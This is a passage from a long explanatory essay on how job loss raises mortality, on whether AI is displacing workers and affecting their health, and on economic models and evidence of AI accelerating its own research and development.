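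Lost income is the most obvious way unemployment could shorten lives. In the long run, the men laid off in Pennsylvania earned 15–20% less than they would have otherwise. Sullivan and von Wachter used the relationship between earnings and death rates in their data to calculate that lower pay could explain 50–75% of the long-term rise in deaths, and less stable pay another 20–25%. They cautioned that something else connected with earnings might be responsible. Many Americans also get health insurance through their employer, but the researchers had no data on who lost it.

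Lost income is a weaker explanation for the sharp rise in deaths in the first year after job loss, because poor food and missed check-ups take longer to kill. Sullivan and von Wachter suggest that acute stress, which can contribute to heart attacks and suicide, plays a part.

Drinking probably contributes as well. *Employment Status and Alcohol-Attributable Mortality Risk* reports that unemployed men were 3.68 times as likely as employed men to die of causes due to alcohol, and unemployed women 4.93 times as likely as employed women. In the Finnish data, the long-term unemployed accounted for 6% of the time observed but 20% of alcohol-related deaths. Some of this must be because alcoholics lose jobs. Roelfs and colleagues cite many studies where people drank or smoked more after losing work, and found it harder to give up smoking. But they also cite studies where the long-term unemployed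 drank and smoked less, presumably because they had less money.

The best-known account of the psychological harm comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed during the Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda went there with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel in 1931, when nobody had a job in about three-quarters of the families. Men wandered slowly down the main street, stopping often, and could hardly remember afterwards how they had spent the day. The researchers had expected people to use their free time, but library loans fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free. Women, who still had homes to run, kept more of their old routine.

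Jahoda later argued that a job provides much more than a wage. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a place in society and keeps them active. People rarely take a job for these benefits, but they miss them when the job is gone. The Institute for Work & Health's *Unemployment and mental health* lists similar effects of losing work, including lost contact with colleagues, lower status among friends and family, and a feeling that life is out of one's control. *Unemployment and health* cites research that attributes most of the fall in life satisfaction to losses other than income. It also cites a study in which the mental health of laid-off workers' partners suffered almost as much as the workers' own.

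But the villagers of Marienthal were also desperately poor, living on relief payments worth a fraction of their old wages. The British psychologist David Fryer argued that poverty and uncertainty about the future could explain much of the apathy that Jahoda saw. If he is right, generous benefits would prevent most of the psychological harm of unemployment, whereas Jahoda's view implies that people would need something to do as well.

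### From a relative risk to a number of deaths

The attributable fraction turns a relative risk into a share of deaths. Suppose people in work die at a rate d. Unemployed people make up a share p of the labour force and die at RR times that rate, where RR is the relative risk. The death rate of the whole labour force is then:

(1 − p) × d + p × RR × d = d × (1 + p(RR − 1))

If unemployment is the cause of the difference, the rate would be only d without it. Dividing the excess by the total gives the share of deaths due to unemployment:

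attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

With Roelfs and colleagues' ratio of 1.63 and an unemployment rate of 5%, the fraction of deaths attributable to unemployment is 0.0315 / 1.0315, or about 3.1%. If unemployment rises to 15%, the fraction becomes 0.0945 / 1.0945, or about 8.6%. Total deaths would rise by about 6% (1.0945 / 1.0315). In a labour force of a million people, where 300 of every 100,000 employed people die each year, this would mean about 190 more deaths a year.

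If selection explains most of the gap and the true causal ratio is only 1.2, the same rise in unemployment would increase deaths by about 2%, or 60 a year. So the predicted death toll depends heavily on how much of the gap unemployment causes, which the studies have not settled.

The formula also assumes that the next people to lose their jobs will be like those unemployed now. At 5% unemployment, many of the unemployed have health problems that make it hard to keep a job. If a third wave of layoffs reaches healthy accountants, their risk may be lower. Unemployment may also carry less shame when the neighbours are out of work too, and Roelfs and colleagues cite studies in which it did more harm where it was rare. But finding a job takes longer when many others are looking, and longer spells of unemployment may do more damage.

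The formula also leaves out harm to people other than the unemployed, such as anxious colleagues and depressed partners. It does not specify how long the higher risk lasts. *Interventions to suppress the coronavirus pandemic will increase unemployment* applied the ratios from Roelfs and colleagues to Sweden and assumed that the extra deaths would continue for four years. The original studies followed people for nine years on average, and using that figure would have more than doubled the estimate.

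### Why death rates fall in recessions

In 2000 the economist Christopher Ruhm reported that when a US state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, its death rate fell by about 0.5%, the opposite of what one would expect if unemployment kills. The Batten School, the University of Virginia policy school where he works, puts this at about 11,000 fewer deaths nationwide. Traffic deaths fell by 1–3%, fewer people died of heart attacks, and people smoked slightly less and exercised slightly more. *Deaths Rise in Good Economic Times* (Gerdtham and Ruhm, 2006) found a similar effect of 0.4% in 23 rich countries between 1960 and 1997.

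The pattern has weakened in some later data, and not every cause of death follows it. Ruhm also found that deaths from poisoning, which include drug overdoses, rise when the economy is weak. But the Great Recession of 2007–09 fits the original finding. Across American areas, each percentage-point rise in unemployment went with a 0.5% fall in the death rate. The Mercatus Center's *Recessions Affect Mortality* cites an estimate that this recession gave one in twenty 55-year-olds an extra year of life.

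These findings are consistent with the Pennsylvania ones because the two sets of findings concern different people. Most people keep their jobs in a recession, and most people who die in any year are past working age. Both groups benefit from fewer trucks on the road and cleaner air. Nursing homes also find it easier to recruit staff when other employers are not hiring. People who lose their jobs get these benefits too, but they also lose their income.

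The benefits of a recession can outweigh the harm because unemployment accounts for only a small share of all deaths. At a relative risk of 1.63, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 6% would increase deaths in the labour force by about 0.6%. Only about a quarter of American deaths occur before the age of 65, so this would add less than 0.2% to total deaths. If the recession also reduced everyone's risk by 0.7%, total deaths would fall by about 0.5%, as Ruhm found, even though unemployed people were dying at a much higher rate.

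One analysis of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968, found both effects in the same people. Being unemployed raised the risk of death as much as being ten years older, while a one-point rise in the state's unemployment rate lowered everyone's risk as much as being one year younger. Halliday's *Are Recessions Bad for Your Health?* used the same survey for the years 1984 to 1993 and found that a one-point rise increased working-age men's risk of dying within a year by 6%, with no such effect for women or the elderly. Because the two analyses disagree, the results for working-age men are less certain than the fall in total deaths, which was measured from complete death records.

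Death rates fall in recessions mainly because the economy is less active, so the recession studies are little reassurance about automation. If machines replace workers and output keeps growing, fewer people will drive to work, but trucks will still be on the road and factories will still pollute the air. People would lose their jobs without most of the health benefits of a recession. O'Brien and colleagues' finding that robots raised death rates fits this explanation.

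### Whether welfare protects health

Studies disagree on whether generous unemployment benefits protect health, as they should if lost income does much of the damage. Roelfs and colleagues found about the same hazard ratio in Scandinavia as in the United States, where benefits are lower and many people lack health insurance. This is a crude test, because countries differ in many ways besides welfare. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), a meta-analysis of 104 studies, also found that the size of benefits made no difference to the link between unemployment and mental health. Paul and Moser, however, found that unemployment was linked to greater distress in countries where protection was weak.

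Comparisons within the United States are more informative, because the states share an economy but set many of their own welfare rules. Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (2014), in *Do Generous Unemployment Benefit Programs Reduce Suicide Rates?*, compared states from 1968 to 2008 and found that rising unemployment led to fewer additional suicides where benefits were more generous, though the effect was small. O'Brien and colleagues found that robots caused fewer suicides and overdose deaths among middle-aged men in states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. States with generous welfare may also have better clinics or more cautious employers, which could explain some of the difference, but the two studies found similar patterns after different economic shocks.

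Help with finding work may be as important as money. David Stuckler and colleagues studied 26 European countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that when unemployment rose, suicides rose less where governments spent more on retraining and job placement. A 2016 review of trials by Theresa Moore and colleagues found that group training in job search reduced depression for up to two years, with the largest effect among people already at risk of it.

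### Trials of guaranteed jobs and cash

Randomised trials avoid the selection problem, because chance decides who gets help. In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to everyone who had been unemployed for about a year or more in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly divided 62 people into an early group and a late group, and compared them before the late group started work. The early group had more money and security. They also had more structure to their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose, the same things that Jahoda had found missing in the village 90 years earlier. Their physical health had not improved, but with so few people and only a few months between the groups, the trial could not have detected a modest improvement.

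The trial could not separate the effect of the work from the effect of the wage. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the two in a study of 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. They gave some refugees paid work and others the same amount in cash, and compared both with a control group. Work improved mental well-being much more than cash did, and 66% of the workers said they were willing to carry on for a time without pay. This strongly supports Jahoda, although people confined to a camp may value having something to do more than people who are free to leave home and see friends.

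Cash payments have had mixed effects on health in rich countries. In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 without having to look for work. They later reported less stress and depression than other unemployed people, but fewer than a third of them answered the survey, and those who did may have been happier than the rest. In a larger American trial, the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but this benefit was gone by the second. Sarah Miller and colleagues found no improvement in physical health, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a very small one.

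Most of the Americans in that trial had jobs, so it tested extra income more than protection against losing a wage. All of these trials are too small to show whether jobs or cash prevent deaths. Among 1,000 people of working age, about three normally die each year. If unemployment raised that number by 20%, a policy that removed the whole excess would save less than one life a year, far too few for a trial of this size to detect.

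## Whether AI is taking jobs, and what that does to health

The studies of unemployment and death apply to AI only if AI leaves people without work. Forecasts of job losses often fail to separate four things: tasks that AI can do, firms that use it for them, jobs that disappear, and people who cannot find another job. Software can translate a contract, for example, but a law firm may not trust it to. A firm that does use it may keep its translators to check the results. If the firm lays off a translator, she may find other work within a month or look for two years. The mortality studies cover people who were laid off or unemployed, so nobody can estimate deaths from a count of the tasks AI can do.

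### Where "hundreds of millions" came from

BMJ Group's press release cited no source for the range of tens to hundreds of millions of lost jobs. The range resembles a 2017 forecast by the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consultancy, that automation might make 75 to 375 million people change occupation by 2030. McKinsey started from the share of working hours that existing technology could automate. McKinsey's range is wide mostly because of its assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt that technology. Changing occupation is much less harmful than staying unemployed.

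Weeks before the doctors' article appeared, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They judged what share of the work in each occupation AI could do, and added up the shares. If AI can do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that counts as one full-time job, even if all four people stay employed. The economists expected most of the affected workers to keep their jobs.

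Other writers often drop these qualifications. *Clinical and Operational Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Pharmacy*, a review for pharmacists, reports that AI might eliminate 300 million jobs by 2025. The Goldman Sachs economists had written about jobs being exposed to AI over roughly ten years, and no job losses on that scale had happened by the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) calls "employment exposure" the prevailing euphemism for forecasts of technological unemployment.

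Estimates of exposure also depend heavily on the method. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working with machine-learning researchers, labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702. They estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk. *Risks in the Business of AI* contrasts this with an OECD report's estimate of 9%, which was based on what individual workers do. Many bookkeepers also deal with clients, for example, so software that keeps the books does not replace the whole job.

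More recent forecasts are lower. The World Economic Forum expects AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and destroy 9 million by 2030, according to *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT*. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, from Tufts University, estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are vulnerable, or 2.7 to 19.5 million depending on how fast firms adopt AI. Even losing 2.7 million would be a large shock, since industrial robots eliminated only 420,000 to 756,000 American jobs over 25 years, according to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Estimated Workforce Effects of Automation from AI* (2023). O'Brien and colleagues linked those robots to higher death rates.

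The doctors were especially worried about low- and middle-income countries, Advisory Board noted. According to the pharmacy review, 26% of jobs in poor countries are exposed to AI, compared with 60% in rich ones. But a call-centre worker who loses a job in Manila has less insurance and a smaller welfare state to fall back on than one in Munich. Almost all the research on job loss and mortality comes from rich countries, so the harm to health elsewhere is largely unknown.

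### Firms that use AI

In September 2023, 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. In 2026 the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August. Part of the increase since 2023 comes from a change in the survey question, which first covered AI used to produce goods and services and later covered AI in any business function. The survey also counts a firm where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a firm that has automated its billing department.

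A firm can use AI without cutting anyone's hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, they found no effect on either and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%. Chatbot users reported saving only about 3% of their time. The AI models of 2026 can do much longer tasks without help, so this finding may not last.

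### Young workers in exposed jobs

American payrolls provide the best evidence that some jobs have already gone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations, including software development and customer service, by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and divided them into five groups.

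Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

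Total employment among young people fell by only 2%, far less than 19%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up most of the difference. Older workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample grew by about 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs actually fell. This makes the health effects harder to predict, because the men in the Pennsylvania study had lost jobs they had held for years, and these young people were never hired. People who start work during a recession are a closer comparison. Hannes Schwandt and Till von Wachter found that Americans who entered the labour market in the deep recession of the early 1980s died at higher rates from their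 late thirties onwards, from causes including heart disease, liver disease and drug overdoses. If AI had a similar effect on people who graduated in 2025, most of the extra deaths would not occur until about 2040.

How people use AI seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, to separate occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them from those where they mostly use it for help. Young workers' employment fell only in the first kind. Their employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in the use of AI to automate tasks, and this link weakened steadily with age. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is responsible, because a general slump in office work would not obviously produce it.

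The evidence is weaker after adjusting for education. Without adjustments, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 19 points less growth to 3 points more, so the adjusted result is compatible with both no effect and the full 18-point gap. Adjusting for education might also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach.

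The ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have estimated how many jobs AI has destroyed.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says this timing points to a cause other than AI, and he suspects remote work. New staff learn by watching colleagues and asking questions, which is harder to do remotely, so firms with remote teams have a reason to hire people who already know the job.

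In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied junior hiring using 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The occupations AI can help with are mostly ones people can do from home (the rank correlation is 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI might mistake the effect of remote work for an effect of AI. Analysed separately, a large difference in exposure to either one (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

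They also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than similar firms. They cite an estimate by Natalia Emanuel and colleagues that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates since 2019. Joshua Mask, whose work appears in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026), likewise found no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI.

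Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap for young workers shrank only from 18 points to 15, and remained significant. Lambert and Schindler looked at the junior share of new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at the number of young people employed up to June 2026. The two teams could both be right if remote work caused much of the early fall in hiring and AI has contributed more since. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI on other parts of the labour market.

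Rising interest rates are another possible explanation for the fall in young people's employment. US rates began to rise in March 2022, after technology firms had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the payroll study, rejected its conclusion that AI was behind the fall. Interest rates are a weaker explanation now than they were then, because the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for rates barely changes it.

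Deming suggests in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a post in his newsletter Forked Lightning, that remote work split junior office jobs into standard written tasks, which AI could then take over. If he is right, dividing the lost jobs between the two causes makes little sense, because the losses may have required both.

### People left without work

Unemployment among recent American graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). It is doubtful whether AI has raised this rate. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites a study by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment relative to other people's. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to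 AI.

A 19% gap in exposed jobs can coexist with little extra unemployment because some young people take jobs that do not need a degree, while others stay at university or stop looking for work and so are not counted as unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* puts the share of recent graduates in jobs that do not need a degree at 42%. A graduate who waits tables is disappointed and badly paid, but she has a wage, a routine and colleagues, so the death rates of unemployed people would overstate the danger to her.

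The early figures could mislead in either direction. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses show up before job creation, which would make AI's effect look worse at first than it later turns out to be. But firms that have stopped hiring may start to dismiss people if the software improves. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, researchers and technology executives signed "We Must Act Now", a statement warning that AI could become far more powerful within a decade and displace workers on a large scale. Brynjolfsson was among them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring 'large-scale job displacement'*. This is consistent with his data, because the statement concerns the next ten years. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, compared the situation to "driving in the fog".

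### The health of people who keep their jobs

AI can also affect the health of people who keep their jobs. *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* (Schulte, Kander and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 216 sources on the hazards of AI at work. Of these, 99 discussed stress and fatigue from more intense work, and 93 discussed workers' loss of control over what they do. Only 89 of the sources were primary research, and most of those were one-time surveys, which cannot show whether AI made anyone ill. The review also excluded material that dealt only with benefits. Its counts therefore reflect what researchers worry about and don't measure the size of the harm.

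Panel surveys, which question the same people year after year, give better evidence. Osea Giuntella and colleagues used a German panel from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Health trends in the two groups were similar until around 2015, when German firms began to adopt AI widely. The researchers found no sizeable effect on mental health after that, and a small improvement in physical health, mainly among less educated workers. When they measured exposure by workers' own reports of using AI, they found a modest fall in satisfaction with life and work. The data end before ChatGPT was released, and German workers have unusually strong protection against dismissal, so Americans who use chatbots in 2026 might fare differently.

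Fear of AI may harm health even before AI takes any jobs. In a 2023 survey by the American Psychological Association, 38% of workers worried that AI might make some or all of their duties obsolete. Of those, 64% said they usually felt tense or stressed at work, compared with 38% of those who did not worry. But this may be because anxious people worry more about everything, including AI. *Algorithmic anxiety*, a study of online discussions, quotes an unemployed person who had "massive doubts" that any new career would still exist. Over many years, job insecurity may also damage the heart. Marianna Virtanen and colleagues pooled data on about 174,000 people and found that those who feared for their jobs were 32% more likely to develop heart disease. The figure fell to 19% after they allowed for social class and other risk factors.

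Algorithmic management means using software to assign shifts, set the pace of work, score employees and sometimes dismiss them. A driver may get her next delivery, her deadline and her rating from an app, and have no person to dispute them with. There is little direct evidence on how this affects health, but there is research on electronic monitoring, which employers have used for decades. Rudolf Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples of monitored workers and found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, so monitoring accounted for only about 1% of the variation in stress. Employers usually justify monitoring as a way to improve performance, but the study found no link between the two.

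Monitoring may affect health more if software also takes away people's control over their work. Mika Kivimäki and colleagues followed almost 200,000 Europeans and found that those who had demanding jobs with little control were 23% more likely to develop heart disease. Most of them had human bosses, but losing control to software will probably have a similar effect. Nobody has followed workers under algorithmic management for long enough to check.

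Machines can also take over work that injures people. Another study by Giuntella's group found that US areas with one standard deviation more exposure to industrial robots had about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. The benefit depends on what employers ask of the remaining workers. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries than those without, but 77% more minor ones. The robots did the walking and carrying, while people stood at stations and repeated the same movements faster.

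### If machines could do all the work

The doctors also worried about a world where work is "unavailable or unnecessary". The World Bank's *The Future of Work* traces this idea from John Maynard Keynes, who wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1930, to Wassily Leontief, who wondered in 1983 whether machines would replace workers as they had replaced horses. Armitage argues that general AI would cause such unemployment and so harm the health of whole populations. For timing, he relies on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose predicted date for full automation was 48 years earlier than the one researchers gave in 2022.

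Past automation did not end work, for two main reasons. When machines make something cheaper, people often buy more of it. After American banks installed cash machines, each branch needed fewer tellers and became cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers grew for decades. Technology also creates occupations. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. In a model by Nakamura and Zeira, described on VoxEU, automation need not cause unemployment in the long run, and the Royal Society's *The impact of AI on work* lists new tasks and growing demand among the forces that offset job losses.

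Those new jobs went to people because machines could not do them. A general AI might learn a new occupation as soon as it appeared, and then the second reason would no longer hold. Work would become unnecessary only if machines could do every task, including nursing and plumbing, more cheaply than people, and if customers and lawmakers accepted them. Some jobs would probably survive, since people still pay to watch human chess players decades after computers overtook them, and many countries may insist on human judges. But jobs for a few million judges, priests and athletes would not replace the wages everyone else had lost.

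Some economists reply that people would have work even if machines were better at everything. The number of machines would be limited, so their owners would use them for the most valuable tasks and leave the rest to people. This reasoning is sound, but it does not guarantee that the work would pay a living wage. If a machine can do an hour's bookkeeping for 50 cents, no employer will pay a human bookkeeper much more than that. Horses could still pull carts after the invention of the truck, but the work no longer paid for their feed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960.

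Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, reduces the debate to how soon AI will do many tasks reliably and how many new jobs the economy will create. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, expect rapid progress and few new jobs, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects slower progress. Amodei and Altman know their own systems well but have a commercial interest in making them sound powerful. Job creation is easier to study than future AI, but all the evidence comes from machines that could do only some of what people do.

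Even full automation would not have to make people ill, because the machines could produce more food, medicine and housing than people do now. *Debating the Future of Work* recounts that in 1984 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson found it odd that people dreaded having more free time. The danger is that the income now paid as wages, which is more than half of national income in most rich countries, would go to whoever owned the machines. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks AI could bring great abundance and freedom, but could produce more inequality than the world has ever seen without competition policy and changes to political institutions.

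Oil-rich countries give some idea of what happens when a country's income hardly depends on its people's labour. Around 2010, Equatorial Guinea had an income per head similar to that of some EU members, but the ruling family controlled much of the money, and life expectancy was only about 60. Norway, which puts its oil revenue in a public fund and has good public services, has one of the highest life expectancies in the world. But Norway was already rich, healthy and democratic when it found oil. The main lesson for AI may be that a country whose people can vote is more likely to share the income, and that rules for sharing it are easier to set up before the owners of AI become powerful.

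Evidence also comes from a community that shared such income directly. In 1996 the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina began paying every member an equal share of the profits from a new casino. Jane Costello and colleagues were already tracking local children's mental health when the casino opened. Among Cherokee children whose families rose out of poverty, behavioural problems fell to about the level of children who had never been poor, although anxiety and depression did not improve. The casino also created jobs, which may explain some of the improvement.

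Most of the response would have to come from fiscal and social policy. *Artificial intelligence, recessionary pressures and population health* warns that the usual remedies for a recession, such as public spending and lower interest rates, may not help if employers no longer need the workers. Governments could tax profits and pay everyone an income, but if Jahoda was right about Marienthal, money alone would not be enough. Retirement is the nearest existing test, since retired people have an income without a job or the stigma of unemployment. Studies conflict on whether retiring improves or damages health, and they provide little evidence about people who would never have had a job.

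## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

A machine that could do every job could also do AI research. The doctors' fourth threat depends on whether progress would then keep getting faster, or speed up for a year or two and then slow down because the remaining improvements were harder to find.

### Good's argument of 1965

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, published the classic version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It needs three premises, and Good stated only the first two:

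1. People will build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Each new machine will be so much better at design that it finds the next improvement at least as quickly, even though the easy ones have gone.

Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make. But the first two premises show only that the machine could make some improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or research runs short of something else it needs.

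The doctors relied mainly on the third premise. Federspiel and colleagues described self-improving AGI as a theoretical machine that could rewrite its own code and so become better at improving itself. Their machine starts at the human level and has to improve itself to reach superintelligence, whereas Good's is far ahead of everyone from the start. Armitage made the same assumption when he wrote that an AGI would be unlikely to stay at the human level. If the third premise is false, a general AI could still do great harm, but governments would have more time to react and less reason to single out self-improvement.

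### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model shows what the third premise requires. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same ability needs half the computing power. Let E be research effort and k a constant. Then:

growth rate of S = k × E × S^(−1/r)

The last term represents ideas getting harder to find. The better the software already is, the more effort the next 1% improvement takes. The number r is how many times S doubles for each doubling of research effort. If r is 2 and a company doubles its research effort, S can double twice before growth falls back to its old rate.

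While people do the research, E depends on hiring. If AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in step with S. Replacing E with S gives:

growth rate of S = k × S^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and r = 2, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, and even an endless series of doublings would take only 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model must fail before then. But it might hold for most of that time, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take less than 40 months.

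If r is 0.5, the second doubling takes 24 months, the third takes 48, and ten doublings take about a thousand years. AI does all the research in both cases, but the explosion happens only if r is greater than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1. In the estimates they use, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. They then drop the assumption that research effort grows in step with software, and ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many test results into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency would roughly double research effort.

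The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. The company's engineers said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a productivity gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

However, this conclusion depends on uncertain estimates. They cite another estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would put r near 2 if research inputs still tripled. The threshold would then fall to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they believe the true figure has been rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

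### Chips, experiments and easy gains

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time, but the simple model assumes they need only better software. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for thinking and programming and five for running experiments. An AI that did the first part instantly would double the speed of the project, and an even better AI would speed it up further only if it needed fewer or smaller experiments. If a shortage of chips held total research effort constant, then even with r = 2 the doublings would take 12, 17 and 24 months. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but some algorithms show their advantage only in very large models,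 so researchers can't always test them on small ones.

AI may also run out of the improvements it is good at. It does best on tasks where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, its speed can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to help with the harder parts.

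*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to the model. A better algorithm does not speed up research until engineers build it into a new system and start using that system. A long delay would not prevent an explosion, but would give people more time to notice one starting.

Better AI could also relieve the shortage of chips by earning money to buy more of them. This second loop would probably be slower because it depends on factories and power stations. *Trust and Cooperation* argues that writers on the intelligence explosion dwell on exponential growth and pay less attention to how limited resources slow it. That was a fair criticism of Good, but economists now include those limits in their models, and the dispute is about how soon the limits would matter.

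### How much faster Anthropic has become

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led. The figure also doesn't measure speed, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work while a shortage of chips delayed all of it.

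Anthropic had been more cautious about speed. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The non-profit METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

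METR then made its own estimate, for which its staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. From October 2025, Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR staff involved concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

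METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. If both numbers are right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

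The figure of 1.9 may be too high, because the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low if the index misses some of the models' practical usefulness. The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed.

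Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show competitors how to go faster. This fear is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of the finding.

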